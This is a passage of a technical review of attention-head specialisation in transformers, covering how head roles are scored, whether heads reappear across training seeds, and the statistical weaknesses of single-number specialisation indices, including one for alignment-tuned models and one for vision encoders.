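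An effect can remain significant after correction for multiple tests and still be small. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tested the heads of video-generating models for changes during training. More than half of the heads showed significant changes after the correction, but only a small minority met a minimum effect size.

A statistical correction also cannot fix a badly defined role. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads in GPT-2-small that detect whether a token has already appeared, using sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". In four heads, repeated words attended to their first occurrence at least 51 times as strongly as unrepeated words attended to unrelated earlier words. All four passed a Bonferroni-corrected test with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰, and an untrained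 model had no such heads.

Balogh then gave the heads new words in texts of a fixed length. One of the four heads attended to the earlier text for every new word, as ordinary heads did, even when that text contained only five different tokens. Balogh concluded that it attends to earlier text in general and reclassified it. Another head also responded to every new word once the text contained 50 different tokens. Balogh interprets this head as a detector with a small capacity, but on longer texts it behaved like an ordinary head in this test. The other two heads never responded to more than 4% of the new words.

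### Roles that the scores miss

Voita and colleagues found one role by accident, when a separate measure ranked a first-layer head as far more important than the rest of its layer. The head's largest attention weight was low on average, so it did not look specialised, but its attention maps showed that it pointed to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common words. Pande and colleagues list other roles that they did not test, including joining the pieces of split words and attending to question marks, which Correia and colleagues had found heads doing.

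A score can also define a known role too narrowly. Some heads copy whole multi-token words or names, and they attend to the last token of the word instead of the next token to copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* needed a separate score to find them. The score for ordinary induction heads also simplifies what they do. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that a token following a two-token match gets more than twice as much attention as one following a single-token match. Repeated random sequences contain long exact matches, so these heads probably perform best on them.

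In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a direct test of how much the simple definition leaves out. In small two-layer models, Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's reduction in loss remained. For a previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token preserved 99%. For an induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token preserved about 65%, and adding two-token matches preserved another 10%.

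Some heads match by meaning or sound instead of by identical tokens. Luger and colleagues computed an induction score for Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text. Early induction heads mostly copied literally, but many in the middle layers made looser matches, for example between languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". In a poem, one attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently to predict another line break after the rhyme. The induction score does not count this match because the two words are different tokens.

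The right target may not be visible in the text. Luger and colleagues studied a head that picks out places that do not belong together. In 98% of sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's cities, it attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which a sieve made of place names would not have included. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

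## Whether the same heads appear when a model is trained again

Most of the heads described so far were found in only one trained copy of a model. BERT's head for direct objects, for example, may exist only in the copy that Clark and colleagues studied, rather than in models of its kind generally. To check, researchers train the model again with a new training seed and look for the same heads. Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, they must first use a rule to decide which head in the new model corresponds to which head in the old one, a step called head matching.

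### Matching heads by their attention maps

Bali and colleagues match heads by comparing attention maps. The rows and columns of a map stand for tokens, which are the same in both models, whereas a head's weights depend on its own coordinate system. They choose one model as the anchor and compare each of its heads with every head in the same layer of a retrained model. For each pair of heads, they run both models on the same prompt, write each map out as one long list of weights and take the cosine of the two lists. They average this over all prompts, keep the highest average among the candidates, and repeat the process for every retrained model. The stability of anchor head i is the average of these best matches:

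stability(i) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ s̄ₙ(i, j)

Here N is the number of models including the anchor, and s̄ₙ(i, j) is the average cosine between head i and head j of retrained model n.

Suppose the anchor's layer has heads A and B, and the same layer of a retrained model has heads C and D. Head A has an average cosine of 0.9 with C and 0.4 with D, so its best match is 0.9. If its best match in a second retrained model is 0.5, its stability is the average of the two, 0.7. A head whose best match was 0.7 in both models would have the same stability, so the average doesn't show that A has a close counterpart in one model and a poor one in the other.

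Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 GPT-style models across 26 designs. Twenty-four of the designs combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward parts, and with one of two training algorithms, Adam or AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The researchers trained each of these designs 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two designs are the size of GPT-2-small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and the researchers trained each five times on 9 billion tokens. For the main measurements, they used 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, generated with ChatGPT.

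In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. For comparison, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that splits its weight evenly between that token and the current one have a cosine of about 0.7. The layers after layer 5 were more stable. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower designs.

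In these results, each design has one anchor model, which is compared with every other run. Fifty runs therefore give 49 comparisons, and an unusual anchor would affect all of them. Designs with five runs have only four comparisons.

### What a high stability score shows

Stability can be close to 1 even when the same specialised heads have not returned. Untrained heads attend almost evenly, so two untrained models would score close to 1, and a trained layer whose heads all behave alike would score just as well. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within each layer, and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours most, while those in the middle are the most distinctive. The most stable layers are therefore also the ones where a good match is easiest to find.

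It would help to compare a head's best match in the retrained model with its best match among the other heads in the same layer of the anchor model. If these scored 0.70 and 0.40, the retrained model would have reproduced something particular to that head. If both scored 0.95, the higher match across training runs would show only that the heads in that layer are alike. The middle layers could have more head-by-head correspondence than the raw scores suggest.

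Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates the score. If a head has no true counterpart, and its cosines with unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its expected best match is 0.64 with 8 candidates, 0.68 with 16, and 0.73 with all 64 heads of an 8-layer model. Scores for designs with 8 and 16 heads per layer are therefore not directly comparable. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger number of candidates.

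The procedure also lets two heads share a partner. If head B in the example above has a cosine of 0.8 with C and 0.2 with D, then both A and B match C, and their average best match is 0.85. The best one-to-one pairing, A with D and B with C, averages 0.60. Without one-to-one pairing, which Bali and colleagues consider unnecessary, the score can miss a change in the number of heads of a given type. If the anchor has two previous-token heads and the retrained model has one, both anchor heads get a perfect match. Such changes occurred among the four small models in Wang and colleagues' work on the learning coefficient.

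### Why longer prompts lower the score

Bali and colleagues also measured stability on 20 prompts cut to lengths between 5 and 50 words. Stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. They suggest this is because longer prompts make the interactions between tokens more variable. But some of the fall is geometric and would happen even if every head followed the same simple rule at every length.

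Take one head that attends evenly to all visible tokens and another that always attends to the previous token. In row i, the even head gives a weight of 1/i to each of i tokens, so its squared weights add up to 1/i. Over n rows, they add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is the harmonic number Hₙ (not an entropy here). The previous-token head has a single weight of 1 in each row, since the first token can attend only to itself, so its squared weights add up to n. Multiplying the two maps entry by entry leaves one term of 1/i per row, and these terms again add up to Hₙ. The cosine is therefore

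Hₙ / (√Hₙ · √n) = √(Hₙ / n)

This cosine is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The formula holds for any head that puts all its weight on one token in each row, including a pure sink head. The table also compares a pure sink head with a previous-token head. Their cosine is 2/n because they agree only in the first two rows. In the first row, the token can attend only to itself, and in the second, the previous token is also the first token.

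| Tokens in the prompt | Even head and previous-token head | Sink head and previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

On a five-token prompt, a head that spreads its attention evenly matches a previous-token head almost as well as the average layer 5 head matches its counterpart on the main prompts. Two heads with identical maps have a cosine of 1 at any prompt length, so longer prompts lower the scores of imperfect matches only. That could explain why scores fell the most in the middle layers.

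The fall in scores on longer prompts must come entirely from the later rows of the attention maps. Because of the causal mask, later tokens cannot change earlier rows, so the map for a prompt's first five tokens is the top-left corner of the map for the full prompt. In later rows, heads can attend to more tokens and so have more ways to differ. To test whether retrained heads really agree less on longer texts, one could compute the same scores for heads that have no reason to correspond, such as heads from distant layers, and check whether the scores for true matches fall faster.

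### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Models trained with AdamW had clearly more stable heads than those trained with Adam in the 8- and 12-layer designs and in all designs without feed-forward parts. In the 2- and 4-layer designs with feed-forward parts, the gains were small. Perplexity hardly changed. If weight decay makes the same heads return more often without hurting performance, it is a simple way to help findings about one model apply to others.

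However, weight decay could also raise the similarity score by making attention more even. Smaller query and key weights tend to give attention scores that vary less, so the softmax spreads attention over more tokens. The earlier estimate for heads with random scores, exp(−σ²), gives a cosine between two unrelated heads of 0.37 when the standard deviation of the scores is 1 and 0.78 when it is 0.5, even though the heads' preferences are no more alike. Comparing the entropy of the heads' attention under the two algorithms would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

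The idea of testing weight decay came partly from Bali and colleagues' finding that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. They report the correlation across layers for each of the 26 designs. It is −1 in seven of the eight two-layer designs and +1 in the other. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so only the sign of these eight values is informative.

In the eight four-layer designs, the correlation between the size of a layer's query weights and its stability ranges from −0.22 to −0.96. With only four points, a correlation must be larger than 0.95 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight is. The results are more convincing together, because the correlation is negative in all 18 designs with more than two layers. Even so, a layer's depth could affect both quantities for separate reasons.

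### The residual stream and the importance of unstable heads

Retrained models perform similarly even though their heads differ, so Bali and colleagues expected the residual stream to be more stable than the heads that write to it. They compared the models' residual streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates the similarity between the vectors for every pair of inputs in each model, centres the two tables, and takes the cosine between them. By this measure, the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads.

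The heads and the stream were not on the same scale, though. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves CKA unchanged. Suppose two models have two-dimensional streams, and one model's vectors are the other's turned by 90 degrees. Every vector is at right angles to its counterpart, but the CKA is 1. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a good reason to ignore rotations. Based on experiments on models up to Pythia-70M, it argues that models trained from different seeds learn the same features, but that the features' directions only match after a rotation. The stream will therefore look stable under a measure that ignores rotations where it would not under a direct comparison of coordinates.

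Attention maps need no such correction, since their coordinates are tokens. But a cosine of 0.9 between maps and a CKA of 0.9 between streams do not indicate the same degree of similarity. The stream also contains each token's original vector, so two models that read the same text should agree to some extent before any head has acted. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would make the comparison fairer.

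Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter more. They set each head's output to zero, measured the rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts, and correlated this rise with head stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be more negative in later layers, where the less stable heads were somewhat more important. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The paper's abstract states without qualification that unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than their peers. Their summary for general readers limits this to "some deeper layers", which fits the evidence better.

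### Previous-token heads in 36 models

One can pick a role and check whether each run develops a head for it, rather than compare every head. PolyPythias suits this because van der Wal and colleagues released 154 checkpoints of each run, from the untrained model to the end of training at step 143,000. The new seeds changed both the starting weights and how documents were packed into training batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

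Models of the same size trained with different seeds usually reach similar accuracy, but they often give different answers to individual questions. At the end of training, their agreement on multiple-choice questions was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in their loss and unusual final accuracy. The suite contains no models larger than 410 million parameters. Another group had trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues noted that the checkpoints were not public.

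Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used models trained from nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and computed the average weight each head gave to the previous token. To follow a model's development, Trott took the head with the highest average at each point.

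The timing was very consistent. In models of all four sizes, the highest score began to rise between about 512 and 2,000 steps, or roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. A single smooth curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes.

These high correlations give some information about timing, although high correlations are easy to get when every curve starts low and ends high. If one score jumps abruptly and stays high for the last five of 16 checkpoints, and another does the same for the last four, their correlation is only 0.86. The early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so even a perfect correlation fixes the timing only to within a factor of about two. The correlation also doesn't depend on height, so a score that rises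 to 0.4 can correlate perfectly with one that rises to 0.9.

In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The peak may be higher partly because larger models have more heads. The smallest model has 24 heads and the largest has 384, so the largest model's best head is chosen from 16 times as many. Comparing the same number of randomly chosen heads from each model would remove this advantage.

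The location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Trott also did not test whether the models use these heads, so the results only describe where the heads attend.

### Five ways for heads to be the same

Whether the heads "return" depends on what counts as the same head. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence between models, which the table illustrates.

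| Kind | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do the same job | Both have a head that copies the right name into the answer |
| Developmental | The time at which the heads form | Previous-token heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | The heads are halfway through both models |
| Relational | The links to other components | A previous-token head feeds an induction head |
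| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in similar regions of weight space |

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two heads the same, and treats the other kinds as additional evidence. Induction heads show several of these kinds of correspondence. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training, depend on previous-token heads by definition, and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

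The framework helps reconcile Trott's results with those of Bali and colleagues. Trott's main finding is about development during training, and it holds if any head takes on the role at the expected time. The stability score compares whole attention maps at the end of training and also requires a positional match. If a previous-token head is in layer 3 in one run and layer 4 in the next, Trott's curves are unaffected, but the head may have no good match under Bali and colleagues' rule.

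However, heads moving between layers cannot explain most of the dip in the middle layers, because allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they count different heads. Trott follows the head that best performs one simple role, which is useful to almost any language model. A layer's average stability includes every head, and many may have no simple role that retraining would reproduce.

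Although the studies seem to disagree about position at first, both suggest that training fixes a head's approximate depth but not its exact layer. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at the same depth, and heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer. Layers 3 and 4 in the other study are also neighbours.

The amount of training also differs between the two studies. Bali and colleagues trained their smaller models on 2 billion tokens, which is about when previous-token heads form in the Pythia models. Some heads may therefore still have been changing. But the models the size of GPT-2-small were trained on 9 billion tokens and were also least stable in the middle, so short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

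### Disambiguation heads in nine small models

*Start Making Sense(s)* also tests nine new seeds of Pythia-14M, the smallest of these models. In all nine, attention from ambiguous nouns to the word that settles their meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated", increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

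This may not be independent support for Trott's finding that timing is more consistent than position, because both results may come from the same heads. In the test sentences, the deciding word always comes directly before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would score well. The researchers tested this in the original Pythia-14M by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head with the highest score then attended mainly to "of", although another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". For the nine new seeds, they repeated only the first stage of the analysis, without the inserted words. Trott studied the same nine models and found their previous-token heads in the same two layers, with similar timing.

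The paper also describes the runs as using the same training batches in the same order and differing only in their starting weights. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the batches differed too. The split between layers 3 and 4 therefore cannot be attributed to the starting weights alone.

### When the seed does not retrain the model

Some studies report agreement between seeds without training a second model. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for small sets of up to 12 heads that influence a model's choice between two answer words. They used prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, and measured how the model's preference changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They then searched for heads that accounted for the change by switching heads off and by replacing their outputs with averages from the other condition.

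They ran the search on a single copy of Pythia-410M with five evaluation seeds. They report that, in three of four ways of ordering the letters, it selected the same heads every time. In those three orderings the prompts were also fixed, so nothing relevant changed between runs.

In the fourth ordering, the seed determined a random order for the letters. Li and colleagues list the heads for three of these seeds, in sets of eight, seven and six. They measure the overlap between two sets as the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The three overlaps are 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7. These are far above chance, since random sets of eight and seven heads from the model's 384 would share only 0.15 heads on average. Five heads appear in all three sets, and the smallest set is the seven-head set minus one head.

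Changing the order of letters in the prompts was enough to replace or drop several of the selected heads. If researchers retrained a model, matched its heads to the old ones and found an overlap of 6/9, retraining might have changed nothing. To find out, they would need to repeat the selection on each model with new prompts and check whether the overlap between models was lower than the overlap within one model.

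### The same task with different numbers of heads

The comparisons of attention maps don't test functional correspondence directly. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so for the ten runs of Pythia-160M. The task was again to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The researchers paired each sentence with a second one whose correct answer was a different name. They then ran the model on the first sentence, but replaced the outputs of selected heads at the last token with those from the second. If the model then preferred the second sentence's answer, those heads carried the answer. The researchers called a set of heads sufficient if this worked on more than 90% of 1,000 sentence pairs.

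All ten models solved the task with 91% to 99% accuracy. A single head was sufficient in two of them, four models needed two heads, and three needed three heads. In the last model, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. The threshold exaggerates some of these differences, since a head that carries the answer on 91% of prompts counts as sufficient and one that carries it on 89% does not. But the underlying rates also vary widely. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

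These differences do not come from sampling, because the researchers tested every model on the same fixed set of prompts. Sampling error would be a risk with smaller samples. When the researchers simulated the usual practice of estimating success rates from 100 prompts, in 12% of cases they would have wrongly concluded that one fewer head was enough.

Five other models, which had GPT-2-small's design and different training seeds, gave more consistent results. Exactly one pair of heads was sufficient in each, while the original GPT-2-small needed three heads. The five models shared a training recipe that differed from the original's, so this difference may come from the recipe and not the seed. The test also covers only the heads that act at the last token, so models that need the same number of heads there could still differ in how they prepare the answer at earlier tokens.

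The heads that carry the answer also change within a single run. In the Pythia-160M run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on the task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest sufficient set of heads changed 12 times between successive checkpoints. Two runs that look different at their final checkpoints may therefore have passed through similar arrangements at different times. Comparing several late checkpoints from each run would show whether the difference between seeds is larger than the changes within one run.

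## Comparing whole models with a specialisation index

Matching heads is difficult even between two runs of one design, and there is no exact way to do it when one model has 12 heads per layer and the other has 32. Researchers usually compare such models by reducing each model's head scores to one number, a specialisation index. This makes models of any size easy to rank, but the ranking may reflect the number of heads, the text used for the measurement or how the index accounts for chance.

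### From many scores to one number

To build an index, a researcher scores every head on every text, then averages over texts, heads and layers. The average discards the spread of the scores. If one head in ten has a perfect role score of 1 and the others score 0, the index is 0.1, the same as in a model where every head scores 0.1.

The number of heads can directly affect an index of head diversity that compares pairs of heads. Suppose the index is one minus the average cosine similarity in a layer's full table of head pairs. The table includes each head's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If different heads have no attention in common, the average similarity is 12/144 with 12 heads and 32/1,024 with 32 heads. The index is therefore 0.92 with 12 heads and 0.97 with 32, although the heads in both layers are as different as they can be. Leaving out each head's similarity to itself removes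 this particular bias.

### The Specialization Index

The January 2026 preprint *Alignment Robustness Depends More on Training than Architecture* applies an index of this kind to more than 25 released language models from eight vendor families. It compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers tuned to act as assistants. Part of this tuning uses human preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these preferences and supplies rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

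The preprint's Specialization Index (SI) was 56.3% lower after tuning in LLaMA-3.1 and 7.95% lower in LLaMA-2, but 4.2% higher in Mistral. In the Phi models, which are trained largely on synthetic text, SI stayed near 0.33 across a 10.8-fold range of sizes. The preprint ranks four influences on how well tuning preserves SI, from first to last: training method, sliding-window attention (which limits each token to a fixed number of recent tokens), other features of the architecture, and size. In a forum post, *How alignment affects attention specialization across model families*, the author calls the results "empirical patterns, not causal claims" and asks readers to suggest confounders.

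The preprint's abstract describes SI as a measure of head diversity, but neither the abstract nor the forum post gives a formula. This makes the percentages hard to interpret, because a percentage change depends on where the scale starts. Suppose an index falls by 8%, from 0.60 to 0.55. If heads with no specialisation would score 0.50, half of the specialisation has gone. Without knowing what SI would be for an untrained model, we cannot tell whether 56.3% is a large loss or how it compares with 7.95%.

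One advantage of comparing base and tuned versions is that they share a design, a size and the original training data. But developers usually train a model on example conversations before training it on preferences, so the change in SI may not be due to RLHF or DPO. The prompt format could also matter, because the two models read different tokens if the tuned model gets its usual chat markers and the base model gets plain text. A single token can change the result, as the start token did for the share of sink heads in Mistral-7B.

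An index also discards information about individual heads, which is unusually easy to get when comparing a base model with its tuned version. Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so researchers can compare head 5 in the tuned model directly with head 5 in the base model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in this way, looking for "lexical task heads", which help to represent the task that a prompt sets. These heads were largely the same in both versions and had comparable effects, and for most tasks the tuned models had more of them. This result doesn't contradict the fall in SI, which was found in the LLaMA models. It shows that tuning can leave existing roles in place and add heads to them, which an average over all heads might not reveal.

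### Sliding windows, vendors and the Phi models

The forum post cites Mistral and Gemma-2 as models in which sliding windows preserved specialisation. However, the window in the first Mistral 7B is 4,096 tokens long. On any shorter prompt, every token can still attend to all earlier tokens, as with full attention. If the study used only such prompts, the window could have affected the results only by shaping the heads during training on longer texts.

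Mistral also differs from the LLaMA models in vendor, data and tuning recipe, any of which could explain why its SI rose. LLaMA-3.1 differs from LLaMA-2 in many ways too, including a new tokeniser and far more training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model uses grouped-query attention, unlike the smallest LLaMA-2 model. Mistral 7B also uses grouped-query attention, so that alone cannot explain the large fall in LLaMA-3.1's SI.

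Eight vendor families are too few to separate these influences. Models from one vendor tend to share data and methods, so more of them add little independent evidence. If each family counts as one observation, estimating an average and four influences uses five of the eight degrees of freedom. The ranking of the four influences is therefore a hypothesis, especially because sliding windows are themselves part of the architecture.

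The near-constant SI of the Phi models has at least two possible explanations besides synthetic data. The models could all have an SI close to the value expected by chance, which would mean there was little specialisation to measure. Or the larger models could differ from the smaller ones in ways whose effects on SI cancel out, since developers often change the data and the number of heads along with the size. To test the synthetic-data explanation, one could train models of several sizes on synthetic text and on ordinary text, and check whether SI varies with size only in the models trained on ordinary text.

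### What the noise test could have measured

In the preprint, grouped-query attention was about 5,800 times as sensitive to "random attention noise" as standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values, at matched size. The abstract does not specify where the noise entered, how strong it was or which quantity responded to it. The forum post explains only that the test was used to distinguish models whose low SI is a sign of damage from models whose low SI is healthy.

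These missing details can change such a comparison by a factor of thousands. For example, two heads might each attend to two tokens, with attention scores of 10 and 0 in the first head and 1 and 0 in the second. If noise adds 1 to the lower score in both, the weight on that token rises from 0.27 to 0.50 in the second head but by only 0.00008 in the first, about 3,000 times less. If the noise instead changed the weights after the softmax, both heads would change by the same amount. A grouped-query model whose attention happened to be less sharp could therefore look extremely fragile when noise is added before the softmax and ordinary when it is added after.

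Other noise studies are more specific. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) studied the noise that analogue hardware would add to a transformer. They found that the query, key and value projections were the most sensitive parts, while the feed-forward layers were comparatively robust. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* measures robustness to correlated noise on all input coordinates at once. A model could score well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

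Grouped-query attention could plausibly be somewhat more sensitive because noise in a shared key reaches every head in the group, so errors that would be independent in a standard model occur together. Suppose the response is an average over 32 heads, and noise gives each head an error of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, the average's typical error is 1/√32, or 0.18, times that of one head. If the heads form eight groups of four with identical errors in each group, the multiplier is 1/√8, or 0.35. Sharing keys would thus double the sensitivity. Later layers could amplify the difference, but a factor of 5,800 would need a much larger effect.

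SI's response to noise may also be misleading. If SI measures how much heads differ, independent noise will tend to raise it in a layer whose heads all attend alike, because the noise makes them differ. The relative change will be greatest where SI was lowest. This change would then partly reflect how low SI already was, rather than explain why it was low.

### A ratio with almost nothing underneath

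The figure of 5,800 is a ratio of means over three seeds, which becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose noise changes a grouped-query model's score by 5.7%, 5.8% and 5.9% across three seeds, and a standard model's score by 0.10%, −0.12% and 0.023%. The means are 5.8% and 0.001%, so the ratio is 5,800. If the last value were 0.017% instead of 0.023%, the ratio would be −5,800.

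The standard model's positive and negative changes nearly cancel in this example, so a ratio in the thousands exaggerates its robustness. If we ignore the signs, its average change is 0.081% and the ratio falls to 72. The difference between the two means is a much better summary because it is about 5.8 percentage points in every case. If the preprint's response could only be positive, cancellation was not a problem, but a mean near zero would still make the ratio very sensitive to small errors.

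Rounding can also make the denominator too small. The preprint's protocol uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If the software stores attention weights in this format, noise that would change a weight from 0.901 to 0.902 may leave the stored value unchanged. Repeating the test in 32-bit precision and publishing the six seed values would show how much of the ratio remains.

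### What three seeds can establish

Vendors usually release the result of a single training run, although the Pythia models in *Start Making Sense(s)* are one exception. The preprint compares released models from eight vendor families, so its three seeds can only be evaluation seeds. They cannot show whether a retrained model would have the same SI, and Bali and colleagues found that retraining can change heads considerably.

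When no noise was added, repeating the SI measurement with different seeds may not have tested anything. The preprint used checksums to verify that the prompts were the same each time. A trained model given the same prompts produces the same attention weights, apart from tiny numerical differences, unless something else is random. In the noise test, the seeds presumably changed the noise, so agreement between them would show that the result does not depend on a single draw of the noise.

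The preprint supports the difference in sensitivity with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels on the data and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With three values from each design, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. The real labelling is one of them, so the p-value cannot be below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every grouped-query value is above every standard value. A two-sided test also counts the reversed labelling, which raises the minimum to 0.10. If the test instead swaps the labels within three matched pairs, there are only eight arrangements and the one-sided minimum is 0.125.

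The preprint reports p < 0.05, which an exact test on six seed values cannot produce. The abstract does not state what the test permuted. The test may have estimated the p-value from random shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, about 50 would match the real labelling, give or take 7, so the estimate would fall just below 0.05 almost half the time by chance. The test could also have shuffled the responses of separate heads, prompts or noise levels, of which there are many more. This could give a very small p-value, but it would only show that two particular models differ. With one training run of each design, the design labels can be assigned in just two ways, so no permutation of runs could give a p-value below 0.5.

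Tests that use random draws also have a minimum p-value. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected heads in a vision-language model with random sets of heads from the same layers. It reports that 250 random sets give a minimum of 0.004, which is 1/251. With 20 random sets, which the paper uses for other comparisons, the minimum is 0.048. For training runs, an exact two-sided test needs at least four runs of each design to go below 0.05. Four runs of each give 70 possible labellings and a minimum of 0.029.

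### An index for image models

An index with a published formula is easier to check. He, Li and colleagues (2026) developed the SHS-Index in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*. It is for vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors for a language model. They wanted to know what an encoder loses when most of its layers use windowed attention to save computation. In their design, 28 of the 32 layers split the image tokens into separate blocks of 64, and a token can attend only within its own block. The other four layers use full attention.

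For each head and picture, He and colleagues first add up the attention that each token receives from all the tokens that can attend to it. They then calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that a random object token receives more attention than a random background token, counting ties as half. Suppose two object tokens receive 1.5 and 0.9, and two background tokens receive 1.0 and 0.6. The object token receives more attention in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

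A head that consistently favours the background would have an AUROC below 0.5. Since He and colleagues count this as specialisation too, they fold the score:

SHS = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

The index is the average of this score over pictures, layers and heads. Across 16 released models, the 11 with full attention averaged 0.631 and the 5 with windowed attention averaged 0.585. The lowest full-attention score, 0.610, was above the highest windowed score, 0.586. The researchers also trained one encoder of each kind from scratch under the same conditions. The full-attention encoder scored 0.606 and the windowed one scored 0.577.

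The 16 models provide less evidence than 16 independent models would. Four of the five windowed models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with the same encoder design and different language models, and the fifth has an encoder with the same listed dimensions. If all 16 were independent, a perfect separation would have a p-value of 1 in 4,368. He and colleagues count roughly five independent families of full-attention encoders. If the windowed models form only one family, there are six possible labellings and the minimum p-value is 0.17.

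He and colleagues also report that the index changed by less than 0.002 when the language model grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They take this as evidence that the index is determined by attention design and not by the scale of the language model. But the index measures the encoder, whose size did not change, so the comparison does not test how specialisation depends on encoder size. Encoders with the same listed dimensions can also have quite different scores. InternViT-300M scored 0.610, while the encoder of the same design in InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.641. This 0.031 gap is slightly larger than the 0.029 gap in the controlled pair, so training can apparently shift the index as much as windows do.

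### How windows limit the score

Some of the gap between the designs follows from the formula. The attention weights from each token sum to 1. In a layer with separate blocks, tokens attend only within their own block, so the tokens in each block receive an average of exactly 1, however the head distributes its attention. A block full of object tokens therefore cannot receive more attention per token than a block full of background.

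In the extreme case, a picture has two blocks, one all object and the other all background. Suppose a head gives every object token the same high attention score and every background token the same low one, whether attention is full or restricted to separate blocks. With full attention, every object token receives more attention than every background token, so the AUROC is 1. With separate blocks, all the scores within a block are equal, so every token receives a total attention of exactly 1 and the AUROC is 0.5.

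The effect is weaker in real pictures because many blocks contain both kinds of token. Even so, a lower index for windowed models does not necessarily mean that their heads have learned weaker preferences. To test this, one could impose the windows on the trained full-attention encoder during measurement and recompute the index. Any fall would come from the windows alone, although the altered attention would also change the input to later layers. Computing the index only within blocks that contain both object and background tokens would also make the comparison fairer.

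### Why random heads score above 0.5

He and colleagues describe a score of 0.5 as no separation. That is correct for a single AUROC before folding, but folding moves every chance deviation below 0.5 to the same distance above it. If a random head has AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.54 on two pictures, their average is 0.50 before folding and 0.54 after, because folding changes the 0.46 to 0.54.

The size of this bias depends on the number of tokens. If a picture has m object tokens and n background tokens, and attention is unrelated to the objects, the AUROC has a standard deviation of

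τ = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

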